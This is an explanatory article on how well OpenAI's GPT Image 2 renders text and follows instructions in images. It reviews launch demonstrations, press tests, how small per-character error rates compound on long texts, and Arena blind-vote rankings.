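# Text rendering, multilingual layout and instruction following in GPT Image 2

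## What GPT Image 2 is and why image models misspell

GPT Image 2 is an AI model that creates and edits images from written instructions. OpenAI, the US company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released it on 21 April 2026 with the announcement *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.0* (2026). ChatGPT users reach the model through the product ChatGPT Images 2.0. Developers use it under the name gpt-image-2 through OpenAI's API, which lets their own programs send requests. The model takes text and images as input and returns only images. OpenAI's model page, *GPT-Image-2*, also lists a dated version, gpt-image-2-2026-04-21, which developers can select to keep the model's behaviour constant.

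Much of the interest in the model concerns writing inside pictures. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the release, describes dense text as one of the model's significantly enhanced capabilities. Dense text means hundreds or thousands of characters spread over several regions of one image, as on a poster, a menu, an infographic or an app design. Image generators had handled it badly for years. The Next Web's launch report, *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*, traced the weakness back to DALL·E, the image model OpenAI presented in January 2021.

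### Versions, modes and image sizes

OpenAI's current line of image models began on 25 March 2025, when the company put an image generator inside the language model GPT-4o (OpenAI, *Introducing 4o Image Generation*, 2025). Developers got the same technology in April as gpt-image-1, according to Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2*. GPT Image 1.5 followed on 16 December 2025 (OpenAI, *The new ChatGPT Images is here*, 2025), and GPT Image 2 four months later. OpenAI has since released two successors, Images 2.5 on 8 September 2026 (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, 2026) and Images 2.6 on 4 November (OpenAI, *Introducing Images 2.6*, 2026). In the API, each successor comes as a faster model called Flare and a more precise one called Sunburst.

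ChatGPT Images 2.0 has two modes. Instant mode generates the image directly, while thinking mode adds a reasoning stage before drawing that can search the web. Every ChatGPT user, including those on the free tier, got the product on launch day, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is better at rendering non-Latin text*. Thinking mode requires a paid plan. OpenAI's help article *Images in ChatGPT* lists only Plus, Pro and Business, with Enterprise and Edu to come "soon", and it kept that wording after an update for Images 2.5. The Next Web, however, reported that Enterprise customers already had thinking mode. The API also opened on launch day, with the developer forum post OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-image-2* (2026), although The Next Web had expected it in early May.

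The choice of mode changed the images in the system card's one comparison of the two. OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts to provoke images that break its rules and ran them in both modes, repeating them in thinking mode to collect more data. The share of generated images that broke the rules was 22.0% in instant mode and 6.7% in thinking mode. The rate was lower in thinking mode because OpenAI had trained the thinking model to turn such requests into harmless ones. The test did not measure spelling, but it shows that a result from one mode may not hold in the other.

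Reports on image size conflict. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0, Codex Labs developer training service* (2026) gave a maximum width of 2,000 pixels, Engadget and OpenAI's own forum post gave "up to 2K", and other descriptions of the model speak of 4K. The limits in OpenAI's *Image generation*, the guide for developers, settle the matter for the API. GPT Image 2 accepts any size that meets four conditions:

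- neither edge exceeds 3,840 pixels;
- both edges are multiples of 16;
- the long edge is at most three times the short one, so shapes run from 3:1 to 1:3;
- the image has between 655,360 and 8,294,400 pixels in all.

The upper limit is exactly 3,840 × 2,160, which OpenAI lists as "4K landscape". A square can therefore reach 2,880 pixels a side, and a 3:1 banner 3,840 × 1,280. The API thus supports 4K output, although OpenAI advertised 2K for the launch. OpenAI's *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide* labels anything above 3,686,400 pixels (2,560 × 1,440) experimental. Scenario's *GPT Image 2*, a help page from a company that offers the model on its own platform, applies the same label to GPT Image 2. Even the common 2,048 × 2,048 square exceeds that threshold.

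API users also choose low, medium or high quality. For a 1,024 × 1,024 pixel image, OpenAI gives output costs of $0.006, $0.053 and $0.211 respectively. It charges $30 per million tokens, its billing unit for model output, so these prices correspond to roughly 200, 1,800 and 7,000 tokens. A high-quality image therefore uses about 35 times as many output tokens as a low-quality one, and a test score for GPT Image 2 means little without the quality setting.

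### Three abilities that fail separately

Suppose a café owner asks for a poster that lists twelve drinks and their prices in two columns, with three cups on a shelf above the list. Making this poster requires three abilities.

One task in text rendering is reproducing a given string. If the prompt contains "Cappuccino 4.20", the image should contain exactly those characters in that order. Text fidelity is how closely the text in the image matches the string. It differs from clarity, because a model can draw the misspelling "Cappucino" in crisp letters or the correct word in blurry ones.

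Another is arranging text on the page. The columns should line up, no line should run off the edge, and each price should be beside its drink. The link between a piece of text and the thing it describes is called association. Even when every word and number on a poster is correct, the price of a cappuccino can end up beside the espresso.

The remaining ability is instruction following, which here means drawing the objects a user asks for, in the right number and position. For example, a request for three cups on a shelf should produce exactly three cups, all on the shelf.

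Demonstrations often test only one of these. In March 2025, OpenAI discussed text rendering and instruction following under separate headings. Under instruction following, it said GPT-4o could handle 10 to 20 objects in one image, while other systems struggled with five to eight. To show progress with GPT Image 1.5, OpenAI asked for a grid of 36 items, such as a beach ball and a subway token. The only full word in the grid was "miracle", beside a few single letters and numbers, so a model could fill all 36 cells correctly and still misspell words in a paragraph.

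Layout is harder to isolate because layout errors often look like other kinds of errors. OpenAI's list of remaining limits for its GPT Image models has separate entries for trouble with "precise text placement and clarity" and trouble placing elements in "layout-sensitive compositions". For Images 2.6, OpenAI gave the two problems separate controls. According to its *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide*, the quality setting controls fine detail such as small lettering, while a new complexity setting controls how much the model plans before it draws. If the layout is right but the small print is hard to read, OpenAI advises users to leave complexity unchanged and compare quality levels. It lists no complexity setting for GPT Image 2.

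### From the prompt to the drawn letter

Misspellings can arise at several points between the prompt and the finished picture, starting with how the model processes the prompt. A text encoder cuts the prompt into word pieces. A common word may be a single piece, while a longer one such as "cappuccino" might become "capp", "ucc" and "ino". The encoder replaces each piece with a list of numbers, which training adjusts to capture what the piece means and which other pieces tend to surround it. The list for "ucc" does not explicitly include its letters, one u and two c's.

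The model can still learn a word's spelling indirectly, from training pictures of menus, cups and shop signs that show the word. This works well for common words. For a rare surname or a newly invented brand, there may be no such pictures, and the model has to combine the shapes of word pieces that rarely or never appeared together in training. In its guide to 2.6, OpenAI recommends spelling unusual words and brand names letter by letter in the prompt. The company gives no reason, but the advice fits this account, because the encoder then receives the word as single-letter pieces that show its spelling.

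The next difficulty depends on how the model produces the picture. Most image generators of the past few years, including DALL·E, use diffusion. During training, a network learns to estimate the noise that has been added to real pictures in varying amounts. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, uses the network to estimate the noise, removes a little of it, and repeats this some tens of times. The whole picture sharpens at once, broad shapes first, so a line of text begins as a dark band with roughly the right texture and only later separates into letters. Because the program doesn't draw the word letter by letter, two neighbouring patches can both become the same c, or a letter can be lost between them, and the band still looks like writing.

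Token-by-token generation, also called autoregressive generation, works as a language model does when it writes a sentence. The picture becomes a sequence of tokens, each of which stands for a small part of the image. The model produces them in order, and each one depends on the prompt and on all the tokens before it:

p(x₁, …, xₙ | prompt) = p(x₁ | prompt) × p(x₂ | x₁, prompt) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, prompt)

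When the model generates the sixth letter of a word, its input already includes the tokens for the first five, which should help it keep track of its position in the word. But in the basic form of this method, the model can't change a token once it has produced it, so a wrong letter stays and everything that follows has to fit around it. A diffusion model can change any part of the picture until the last round.

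Compression makes the problem worse under either method. A square image of 1,024 pixels a side has over a million pixels, and generating them one at a time would take too much computation, so most systems generate a compressed version that a decoder turns into pixels. For the models before GPT Image 2, OpenAI publishes the number of tokens used for an image of this size: 272 at low quality, 1,056 at medium and 4,160 at high. These numbers fit a square grid of 16, 32 or 64 tokens a side with one extra token per row. The counts for portrait and landscape formats fit the same rule, though OpenAI does not describe the grid.

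If that reading is right, a token at low quality covers a block of 64 × 64 pixels. In small print, with letters about 10 pixels wide and lines 20 pixels apart, that single token has to encode the shapes of about 18 letters. At high quality, the block shrinks to 16 × 16 pixels and holds one or two letters. The bar that distinguishes an e from a c may be one pixel thick at this size, and a system trained to make compressed pictures look right overall is penalized very little for dropping it. The Verge reported that the 2025 model tended to make mistakes on "really small text", which is consistent with this account. Such small strokes matter even more in scripts that join their letters or place marks above and below them.

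Small errors matter more in text than in the rest of a picture. There are many acceptable ways to draw a maple leaf, and few viewers would notice if one lobe were too long, but a medicine's name or a telephone number has to be exactly right. A wrong digit is also hard to spot because 4.20 and 4.70 look equally plausible on a menu, so the reader has to compare the picture with the original text to find the mistake.

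### What OpenAI has disclosed about the design

OpenAI (2025) gave a partial answer for the 2025 model in an addendum to the GPT-4o system card, which describes DALL·E as a diffusion model and 4o image generation as "an autoregressive model natively embedded within ChatGPT". The Verge reported that the model works from left to right and top to bottom, much as people write. Gabriel Goh, who led the image work at OpenAI, speculated to The Verge that this could explain the better text. The comparison with handwriting is loose, though. A headline 160 pixels tall would span ten rows of the grid that the token counts suggest, so the model would produce the top slice of every letter in the line before the second slice of any.

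Whether diffusion also plays a part can only be inferred. OpenAI's March 2025 launch page, which survives in Swedish as *Vi presenterar bildgenerering med 4o* (2025), includes a generated photograph of a whiteboard, and its prompt dictates the line "tokens -> [transformer] -> [diffusion] -> pixels". Read literally, that describes a token-by-token model that passes its output to a diffusion model, which produces the pixels. But the line is sample text for a demonstration of handwriting, and OpenAI did not present it as a specification. The newsletter Interconnects AI gave a similar two-stage design as the "best guesses" of outside observers. The German technology site heise online also attempted a reconstruction in *Image generator from GPT-4o*. It cited Parti, an autoregressive image model that Google presented in 2022, as a forerunner, and said its analysis rested on assumptions.

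Less is known about how GPT Image 2 works. The Next Web reported that OpenAI described it to reporters as a "generalist model" and as "GPT for images", but declined to say whether it uses diffusion, token-by-token generation or a mixture. The system card does not discuss architecture. The Next Web also wrote that the model integrates OpenAI's "O-series reasoning architecture", but in the card OpenAI refers only to "our reasoning stack".

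The pricing is a small clue that something changed. With GPT Image 1, a high-quality portrait of 1,024 × 1,536 pixels cost 50% more than the square, in line with its extra pixels. With GPT Image 2, the portrait costs less than the square, $0.165 against $0.211. OpenAI notes that a larger image can sometimes use fewer tokens but does not explain why. The old grid therefore cannot simply carry over to the new model. Billing by the token does not prove that the model draws token by token, and any claim that a particular architecture explains GPT Image 2's spelling is a guess.

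### How small error rates add up

Whatever causes the misspellings, a longer text is more likely to contain one because each character is another chance for an error. Suppose the model gets each character right with probability p, and errors are independent of one another. Then a text of n characters has no errors with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.999, a 1,000-character poster contains one error on average and has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing none. Raising p to 0.9999 increases that chance to about 90%.

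| Chance that each character is right | Flawless at 20 characters | Flawless at 100 characters | Flawless at 1,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 82% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.9999 | 99.8% | 99% | 90% |

A model in the top row would usually spell headlines correctly but would almost never complete a full page without a mistake. A model would need a p of about 0.99995, or one error per 20,000 characters, to produce a 1,000-character poster without errors 95% of the time.

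Real errors are unlikely to be independent and probably cluster in small print, unfamiliar names or scripts that the model handles badly. At the same average error rate, this clustering leaves more images with no errors. If errors came in groups of five, still averaging one error per poster, about 82% of posters would have none and the rest would be visibly bad. If a test reports only the accuracy per character or only the share of usable images, readers can't calculate the other without knowing how the errors are distributed.

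Repeated attempts improve the odds. At 37% per attempt, a user needs 2.7 attempts on average to get a flawless poster, and the chance that at least one of eight is flawless is about 97%. Showcase images can benefit from the same kind of selection. OpenAI captioned the whiteboard photograph "Best of 8", and other pictures on the same page are labeled from "Best of 1" to "Best of ~16". Picking the best of eight also requires a person or program that can find the errors.

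Thinking mode might do part of that work. In the system card, OpenAI describes it as adding reasoning and tool use to image generation, so the system can use live web search results, generate several images from a single prompt and develop a basic prompt into a "well-researched and thought-through final image". In the forum post, OpenAI adds that the mode can transform inputs, produce variations and "self-check". eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Images 2.0, Bringing Reasoning to AI Image Creation* (2026) and The Next Web both report that it plans the layout or composition first, which is plausible but more specific than OpenAI's wording in those two documents. OpenAI doesn't give the order of the steps in either document, or explain whether the self-check compares the drawn text with the requested text character by character, or how often a failed check leads to a new attempt. A check that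 caught most wrong letters would considerably raise the share of flawless posters, even if the underlying model drew no better.

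## What OpenAI claimed and showed at launch

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Images 2.0 with an announcement page, a livestream, posts on X and a closed briefing for journalists. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, hosted the livestream on 21 April 2026, and the forum notice *Livestream starting now* (2026) lists the six researchers who joined him. OpenAI based its case for the model's text rendering on what these presenters said and the pictures they showed.

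### The claims

In Thurrott's *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT Images 2.0*, a company representative told the site that the model was "significantly better at following detailed instructions, rendering dense text, placing objects accurately" and worked across more languages. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Claims ChatGPT Images 2.0 Can Think* quotes the announcement page's list of details that image models often get wrong, which includes small text, icons, interface elements, dense compositions and "subtle stylistic constraints". MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 With Thinking Capabilities and Better Text Rendering* adds that the model can accurately place objects and relate them to one another.

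OpenAI claimed "significant gains" in Japanese, Korean, Chinese, Hindi and Bengali. These gains are relative to an older model and don't show how many characters still come out wrong. The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT Images 2.0* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's posts on X, uses the broader phrase "accurate across languages". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils Image Model That’s Better at Charts and Diagrams* (2026) reported a claim about content as well as lettering, that users would be able to create accurate, complex charts and scientific diagrams.

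The researchers made stronger claims on the livestream. *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Launch* (Shapiro, 2026), an article written with help from two chatbots, mostly paraphrases their remarks. Kenji Hata said that producing a single word without a typo used to be a challenge, while finding a typo in the new model's output is now difficult. Kiwhan Song said the model could produce a full page of text, or a whole magazine layout, without errors. Boyuan Chen said the same of pages in Hindi, Chinese, Korean and Japanese, and attributed the earlier trouble to each language having thousands of characters, compared with 26 letters in English. Chinese and Japanese do have thousands of characters. Hindi has about 50 basic letters and Korean 24, but both scripts combine them into far more shapes, so the model still has many forms to learn.

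The size of the improvement OpenAI claimed depends on which earlier model it was comparing against, and two accounts differ on this. Willison (2026), in *Where’s the raccoon with the ham radio?*, heard Altman compare the step from gpt-image-1 to gpt-image-2 with the step from GPT-3 to GPT-5, two OpenAI language models released about five years apart. That comparison skips GPT Image 1.5. In Shapiro's account, Altman compared the new model with "the previous image model", which would be GPT Image 1.5.

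OpenAI also named some limits. According to PetaPixel, the company warned of trouble with precise physical reasoning and advised extra review of highly detailed diagrams. *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Images 2.0*, SuanNi's summary for AI developers, lists origami folding guides, Rubik's Cubes and densely packed sand as still difficult, and recommends checking the labels on precise medical or mechanical diagrams. These limits considerably qualify the claim in Bloomberg's report. A teacher could use the model to draft a diagram of the heart, but would still have to check that each label pointed to the right chamber.

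### Covers, posters and a manga

According to Marketing Edge (2026), the model made every image card on the announcement page, so the page was also OpenAI's main demonstration. Many of the examples were magazine covers. On the livestream, Gabriel Goh used instant mode to turn a photograph of four researchers into a cover. Trilogy AI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Explained*, whose account of the demonstrations is based on the stream's captions, describes deliberately placed text and a coherent layout without obvious gibberish.

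Another sample was the cover of an invented magazine called Open Scifi. Franzen (2026), in VentureBeat's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 is here and it does multilingual text*, found that every headline, the volume number and the "Display until" date on the barcode were crisp. Axios' *Images in ChatGPT are getting a major update* (2026) includes two more covers. One has a red panda cub under the title "RED PANDA", with an "Endangered" stamp and a map of Asia. The other, titled "Images 2.0", shows a woman in futuristic glasses amid neon lettering.

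These covers are better evidence of spelling and layout than of the model's ability to reproduce supplied text exactly. When a user leaves a magazine cover's wording open, the model can choose its own headlines and any correctly spelled one will do, whereas a shop that supplies 40 product names needs those exact names.

The inside pages were more crowded. SuanNi describes a magazine page that combines scientific charts, medieval manuscripts, plant drawings, climate graphs and screenshots without arranging them in a rigid grid. Among the posters PetaPixel reproduced, one with a worn look is titled "6 Biggest Design Trends in 2025". It lists six trends, matching the title: Humanized AI, Maximalist Type, Tactile Collage, Eco-Utility, Modular Grids and Nostalgic Futures. A much sparser poster announces that Kizuno, a matcha café, is opening in Brooklyn Heights. It shows a glass of iced strawberry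 matcha in green and pink layers, with little text.

SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI engineers asked the model to look through the company's online store and advertise whatever was in stock. A poster in PetaPixel's selection appears to be the result. It shows a white jersey, a brown hoodie, a silver keychain, a black cap, notebooks, two mugs and a green T-shirt, with the branding "Research & Deployment Co." This example is easier to check than an invented magazine because anyone could have compared the poster with the store that day.

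The team used a manga to demonstrate consistency across pages. In thinking mode, the model turned one selfie and one prompt into three pages of a Japanese-style comic with the same characters, drawing style and story throughout. The announcement page included a separate Japanese adventure manga, and SuanNi reports that its dialogue was spelled correctly.

### Diagrams, interfaces and a scannable code

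One picture shows a classroom blackboard with a proof, in diagrams and algebra, that consecutive odd numbers add up to perfect squares:

1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2n − 1) = n²

The usual picture proof starts with one dot. Adding three dots in an L shape around it makes a 2 × 2 square, adding five more makes a 3 × 3 square, and so on. The layer that completes the k × k square has k² − (k − 1)² = 2k − 1 dots, which is the next odd number. A blackboard like this tests more than spelling, because one extra dot would spoil the proof. But the proof is common in textbooks, and the model's training data may well have included many drawings of it.

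The interface examples included a computer desktop with dozens of objects. SuanNi calls their placement "pixel-perfect" and the result indistinguishable from a real screenshot, but cites no measurement for either claim. Pixel-perfect placement would require a target layout with known coordinates, which a written prompt rarely supplies.

OpenAI's prompting guide contains prompts that readers can try themselves. One prompt in the current edition asks for a phone app for a local farmers' market, with a white background and set in an iPhone frame. The app should have a simple header, a short list of vendors with small photos, a "Today's specials" section, and the location and opening hours. The prompt specifies no wording except "Today's specials". The prompt for a biology diagram is much stricter. It specifies the title "Cellular Respiration at a Glance", three stages (glycolysis, the Krebs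 cycle and the electron transport chain), eight molecules from glucose to H2O, and arrows connecting the steps, so readers can check the output for each item. The sample pictures in this edition come from Images 2.5 and 2.6, so only the prompts are useful for judging GPT Image 2.

In one demonstration of very fine detail, the model generated an image of a heap of thousands of grains of rice, with writing on a single grain. In another, it gathered reactions from Threads, LinkedIn and Reddit to "Duct Tape", the code name under which OpenAI had publicly tested the model before launch, and combined them in one image with a QR code. Team members scanned the code during the stream, and it opened ChatGPT.

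That scan is stronger evidence than a presenter's impression, since a phone either reads the code or doesn't. But it doesn't prove that every square was right, because QR codes contain spare data that lets a phone recover the link with roughly 7% to 30% of the code damaged, depending on the version. Thinking mode can also use tools, so an ordinary program may have produced the pattern.

### Designs in other scripts

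OpenAI's multilingual examples ranged from a few words to a full page. The broadest was a photorealistic image of nine art books on bookshop shelves. According to SuanNi, the titles are in Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Telugu, Tamil, Urdu, Gujarati, Kannada and Odia. Hindi and Marathi share a script, so the image covers eight writing systems. Of these languages, only Hindi and Bengali are on OpenAI's list of improved languages. The image shows that the model can draw the scripts, but each title is only a few words long, and a full page of Odia would be a far harder test.

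On the livestream, the team showed a Japanese bakery poster with the OpenAI logo worked into a piece of bread, and a poster that mixed French, Chinese, Japanese and other languages. Nithanth Kudige presented a Hindi recipe, which had the densest text of the three, and Shapiro saw no errors in it. PetaPixel published a Korean advertisement for a stay in a hanok, a traditional house, with a woman in Korean dress drinking tea beside a courtyard.

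Franzen also describes a diagram of the water cycle with Korean labels and explanations. OpenAI's standard for such images was that the text be "rendered correctly" and that the language flow coherently. A label can fail either requirement, for example if perfect characters form an unnatural sentence or if a good sentence contains one malformed character. Someone who doesn't read Korean can't judge either, and can easily mistake a well-drawn but meaningless label for a correct one.

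### The PowerPoint demonstration

At the press briefing, Adele Li, OpenAI's product lead for ChatGPT Images, demonstrated the model by uploading a complex PowerPoint file about internal product strategy. According to Franzen, the model condensed the main data, identified the correct logos and produced a professional poster in the style of the original file.

The model could make a mistake at several steps in this task. It has to read the slides, decide what matters, leave out most of the file, copy the chosen figures and names correctly, and keep each figure with its heading. Franzen's account supports the general impression of success but gives no figures from the file. The file is internal, so outsiders can't check whether the poster's numbers match it.

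### What selected pictures can establish

If OpenAI shows a genuine example of a correct page of Hindi, that proves the model can produce one. The number of attempts it took also gives some evidence of the model's accuracy. Suppose a 1,000-character page came out flawless within about a hundred attempts. That would be unsurprising if 1% of attempts succeeded, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 99.5% per character if errors are independent (0.9954¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1%). A much less accurate model would be unlikely to produce such a page in that many attempts.

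Readers can't tell from examples how often the model succeeds, because they don't see the failures. If only one poster in ten were free of errors, producing 20 flawless posters for a gallery would take about 200 attempts, which would cost an outside developer around $42 at the API price for high-quality square images. A model that succeeded nine times in ten would need only 22 or 23 attempts, and visitors to the gallery would see no difference. In 2025, OpenAI labelled its showcase pictures with the number of attempts behind them, but PetaPixel's reproductions of the 2026 pictures don't include these counts.

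Live demonstrations give OpenAI less room to select the best outputs, but the livestream included only about six images with substantial text, too few to show that the failure rate is low. Even if all six were first attempts and had no mistakes, a model that failed 39% of the time would have a 5% chance of getting all six right (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). The team also chose the prompts and could have tried them beforehand.

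The missing prompts also make it harder to judge whether the model rendered text correctly. In one showcase picture, a professor in a lecture hall points at a slide. PetaPixel's caption gives the slide's title as "GPT ImagenGen 2", but OpenAI's release notes call the product ImageGen 2.0. The model may have misspelled the name, the caption writer may have misread it, or the prompt may have contained that exact string. Only the last would count as perfect text fidelity, and the prompt would show whether that happened.

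### The 99% figure

After the launch, The Next Web wrote that Images 2.0 "claims approximately 99% accuracy in text rendering" in any language and script, and added that independent tests would have to confirm it. The article cites no test or OpenAI document for the figure. Two days after the launch, *OpenAI Launches GPT-Image-2 with 99% Text Accuracy* (van Weelie, 2026) described it as "character-level" accuracy, also without citing a test, and referred readers to OpenAI's announcement for details. PetaPixel's long quotations from that announcement contain no percentage. By June, Luma's *GPT Image 2* (2026), a guide from a company that offers the model on its own platform, gave "95%+", also without a source.

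No earlier source for the figures was found, and without a test it is impossible to say what was counted. The unit matters a great deal. A model that got 99% of characters right would almost never produce error-free pages like Song's, while one that made 99% of 1,000-character posters flawless would get only about one character in 100,000 wrong. The two published figures might describe the same performance, since a model that gets 99% of characters right would spell about 95% of five-letter words correctly (0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95). Neither figure is evidence about GPT Image 2, because no measurement supports it.

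OpenAI appears to have published no benchmark of text accuracy with the release. Franzen wrote that the company gave VentureBeat no benchmarks before the launch, and the tests in OpenAI's system card concern images that break the company's rules. A useful text benchmark would include the exact strings requested, the mode and quality setting, the number of attempts and the rule for counting errors. OpenAI's current prompting guide leaves users to check whether every word is legible and matches the requested text.

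## Press tests and blind preference votes

Reviewers began testing the model with their own prompts on launch day, and a few had access earlier. Each ran only a handful of tests. Two voting sites have collected far more comparisons between GPT Image 2 and its rivals, but each vote records only which of two images someone preferred.

### What reviewers asked for

TechCrunch asked GPT Image 2 for a Mexican restaurant's menu and compared it with one from an older model, which had misspelled the names of dishes. This suggests that spelling had improved a lot, but one menu from each model isn't enough to show how often either misspells words.

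Axios' *Hands-on with ChatGPT's powerful new image engine* (2026) covers the widest range of requests, several of them involving text. Its reporter had access to the model for a day. The model made a poster for a fictional Mike Allen look-alike contest in Washington Square Park and an infographic making the case against candy corn. It also turned photographs of the reporter playing softball and a 13-year-old playing soccer into trading cards with names, positions and team logos, using details from their uniforms. Axios judged that it excelled at the cards, but found that its cheat sheet for the tile game mahjong, though accurate, "lacked polish".

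The newspaper request went worse. The reporter asked for a mock front page, the "Smart Brevity Times", based on the latest Axios headlines. The first version used old articles. The second had the current stories but looked more like a mock-up than a finished newspaper. These were problems with research and design, respectively, rather than spelling. Axios doesn't say which mode produced each picture, but it blames the added reasoning for long waits, which suggests at least some were made in thinking mode.

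ZDNET focused on its own branding. According to CW Pakistan, ZDNET's reviewer found that a pre-release version struggled to reproduce logos consistently. After the launch, the reviewer used a ChatGPT Plus account with the reasoning features on and uploaded the ZDNET logo as a separate file instead of relying on existing web pages. The infographics improved significantly, but both the model version and the source of the logo had changed, so it's unclear how much each contributed. Uploading the logo is still a sensible precaution for users who need to reproduce one.

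Engadget also tried the model before its release, with three requests about a cat. The reviewer first asked for a tortoiseshell cat in the pixel-art style of the third generation of Pokémon games, thought this a hard test because image models tend to struggle with pixel art, and called the result "commendable". The reviewer then asked only to convert the image to a PNG with a transparent background. The transparency worked, but the cat changed slightly. The last request was for a four-page manga about the cat's sunny day beside a city stream, and the reviewer named no faults in it.

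The Decoder's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a breakthrough that could fundamentally reshape graphic generation* tests instruction following with a prompt for a realistic photograph of a monkey with a pink banana, sitting on a tiger, while behind them a horse rides an astronaut. Pictures of people on horses are common and the reverse is very rare, so a model that relies on familiar scenes will tend to put the astronaut on top. Instant mode and thinking mode both got it right, but the instant-mode picture looked slightly artificial, while the thinking-mode picture looked much more like a photograph. The prompt repeats in several wordings, partly in capitals, that the horse is the rider, so the test shows that the model can follow an emphatic instruction. A prompt that mentioned the horse's position only once might work less well.

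### The missing raccoon

The developer Simon Willison gave the most exact account of a test, including the commands and settings. Willison asked for a picture of a raccoon holding a ham radio in the style of *Where's Waldo?*, the children's books in which readers search a crowd for one figure. Willison first ran the prompt on gpt-image-1 in ChatGPT and couldn't find a raccoon in the crowd. Willison then ran it on GPT Image 2 through the API without setting a size or quality. The resulting image had a ham radio booth, a lake and many people, but Willison again couldn't find a raccoon.

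Willison then set the quality to high and the size to 3,840 × 2,160. This time the image showed a raccoon with a radio at the bottom left, which Willison called "quite easy to spot". The image took 13,342 output tokens and cost about 40 cents. Because Willison changed both settings together and ran each version once, either setting or luck could explain the raccoon's appearance.

Google's models failed in another way, by including the requested raccoon but making it too easy to find. Nano Banana 2 put the raccoon in an amateur radio booth in the middle of the picture, and Nano Banana Pro drew it larger than everyone else, with a white border around it. Willison concluded that OpenAI had taken the lead from Google, "at least for the moment", but called this kind of test "somewhat foolish".

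Willison also tried having other models check the pictures. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 answered that the gpt-image-1 picture contained at least one raccoon but couldn't locate it. Willison traced this answer to an instruction card in the picture's corner. Later, a reader asked ChatGPT to circle the raccoon in a picture where Willison had found none, and it returned a version with a red circle around a raccoon that wasn't in the original. An automatic check can fail in the same way if the checking model is primed to find what the prompt asked for, and thinking mode's self-check could share this weakness.

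Four days after the launch, Willison (2026) posted a picture that another user had made with ChatGPT Images 2.0 by combining several well-known test prompts. It shows a horse riding an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle with a police car in pursuit. The model again drew The Decoder's unusual rider, this time in a busier scene. It also gave the astronaut grasping toes and added a road sign that read "WHY ARE YOU LIKE THIS". Willison checked the prompt and confirmed that the user had not requested the sign. The sign is funny and correctly spelled, but unrequested text would be a serious fault on a client's poster.

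### Which errors recur

Axios, Engadget, The Decoder and Willison report various faults, but no misspelled words. That is a notable change, since image models are known for spelling mistakes. It is still weak evidence of accuracy on dense text, because many of the pictures contained few words and none of these reviewers reported checking a long text against its source letter by letter.

The clearest recurring fault is that the model copies existing pictures inexactly. The cat in Engadget's test changed during a file conversion, and ZDNET's logo varied from one image to the next. Both reviewers saw this in pre-release versions, and ZDNET's results improved after the release, so the released model may do better. Two of Axios's pictures and The Decoder's instant-mode photograph also looked unfinished.

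Only Axios reported that the model used outdated information, and only Willison reported a missing object and an object the prompt hadn't asked for. Nobody reported a miscount, but hardly any of the prompts specified a number of objects.

These tests can't show how often any of the errors occurs, because reviewers mostly made one attempt per prompt. Single attempts are especially unreliable for comparing models. If two equally good models each produce a hidden but findable raccoon half the time, one run of each has a 50% chance of making one model appear better. The reviewers also had no common standard. Axios judged accuracy and polish separately, while Willison wanted an object that was present but hard to find. A reviewer who only checked for a raccoon would have passed both of Google's pictures.

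### How a vote becomes a score

Blind voting replaces the single reviewer with a crowd. On Arena, formerly LMArena, a user types a prompt, sees two images from unnamed models and votes for the better one. Hiding the names keeps a company's reputation from influencing the choice. The site converts the votes into Elo scores, a system that originated in chess. If models A and B have scores R_A and R_B, the predicted share of votes for A is:

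P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

If two models have equal scores, the exponent is zero and each should get half the votes. The site chooses the scores that make the formula's predictions best match the votes it has collected. Only the gaps between scores matter, so adding 100 points to every model's score would leave the predictions unchanged.

Arena announced on X that GPT Image 2 had taken first place on all its image leaderboards. In text-to-image, it scored 1,512, which was 242 points ahead of the runner-up, Nano Banana 2 with web search, and the largest gap Arena had seen. By the Elo formula, GPT Image 2 should win about 80% of its votes against the runner-up, since 1/(1 + 10^(−242/400)) ≈ 0.80. Its leads in editing were smaller, at 125 points for edits to a single image and 90 for edits that combine several. The same formula gives expected win rates of 67% and 63% for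 these.

The Next Web reported that the model reached first place within 12 hours of launch. The Decoder had noted before the official release that the model was already appearing on leaderboards, so its rise was less sudden than it sounds.

### Votes on text

The 242-point lead covers prompts of every kind, so it doesn't measure text rendering alone. For example, if a fifth of prompts asked for text, a model could win 80% of all votes while winning 60% on those prompts and 85% on the others. To show such differences, Arena sorts its prompts into seven overlapping categories, chosen after analysing more than 4 million prompts. About 43% of prompts fall under photorealistic and cinematic imagery, and 10% under 3D work. Text rendering has its own category, for prompts that explicitly test whether a model can write readable, accurate text.

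A model's rank in text rendering can differ from its overall rank. GPT Image 1.5 was generally first overall in late January 2026. On 9 April, twelve days before GPT Image 2 came out, Arena (2026) ranked a Google model first in text rendering with 1,292 points and OpenAI's best model third with 1,256. A 36-point gap predicts a 55–45 split in votes between the two, so Google's advantage was modest. The size of a model's improvement can also differ between text rendering and the overall ranking. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reports that the new model scored 79 points more than its predecessor overall and 91 more in text rendering.

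Even this category measures spelling only roughly. Arena's example asks for a cartoon character among flowers, with an inspirational Spanish sentence of 61 characters, including spaces. If one model gets 99.9% of characters right and another 99.99%, with independent errors, the first would write the sentence flawlessly 94% of the time and the second 99.4%. Both would succeed in about 93% of the pairs, so voters would have to choose based on the drawing, colours or lettering style. A ranking based on short sentences could easily miss the wide gap between these models on a 1,000-character poster.

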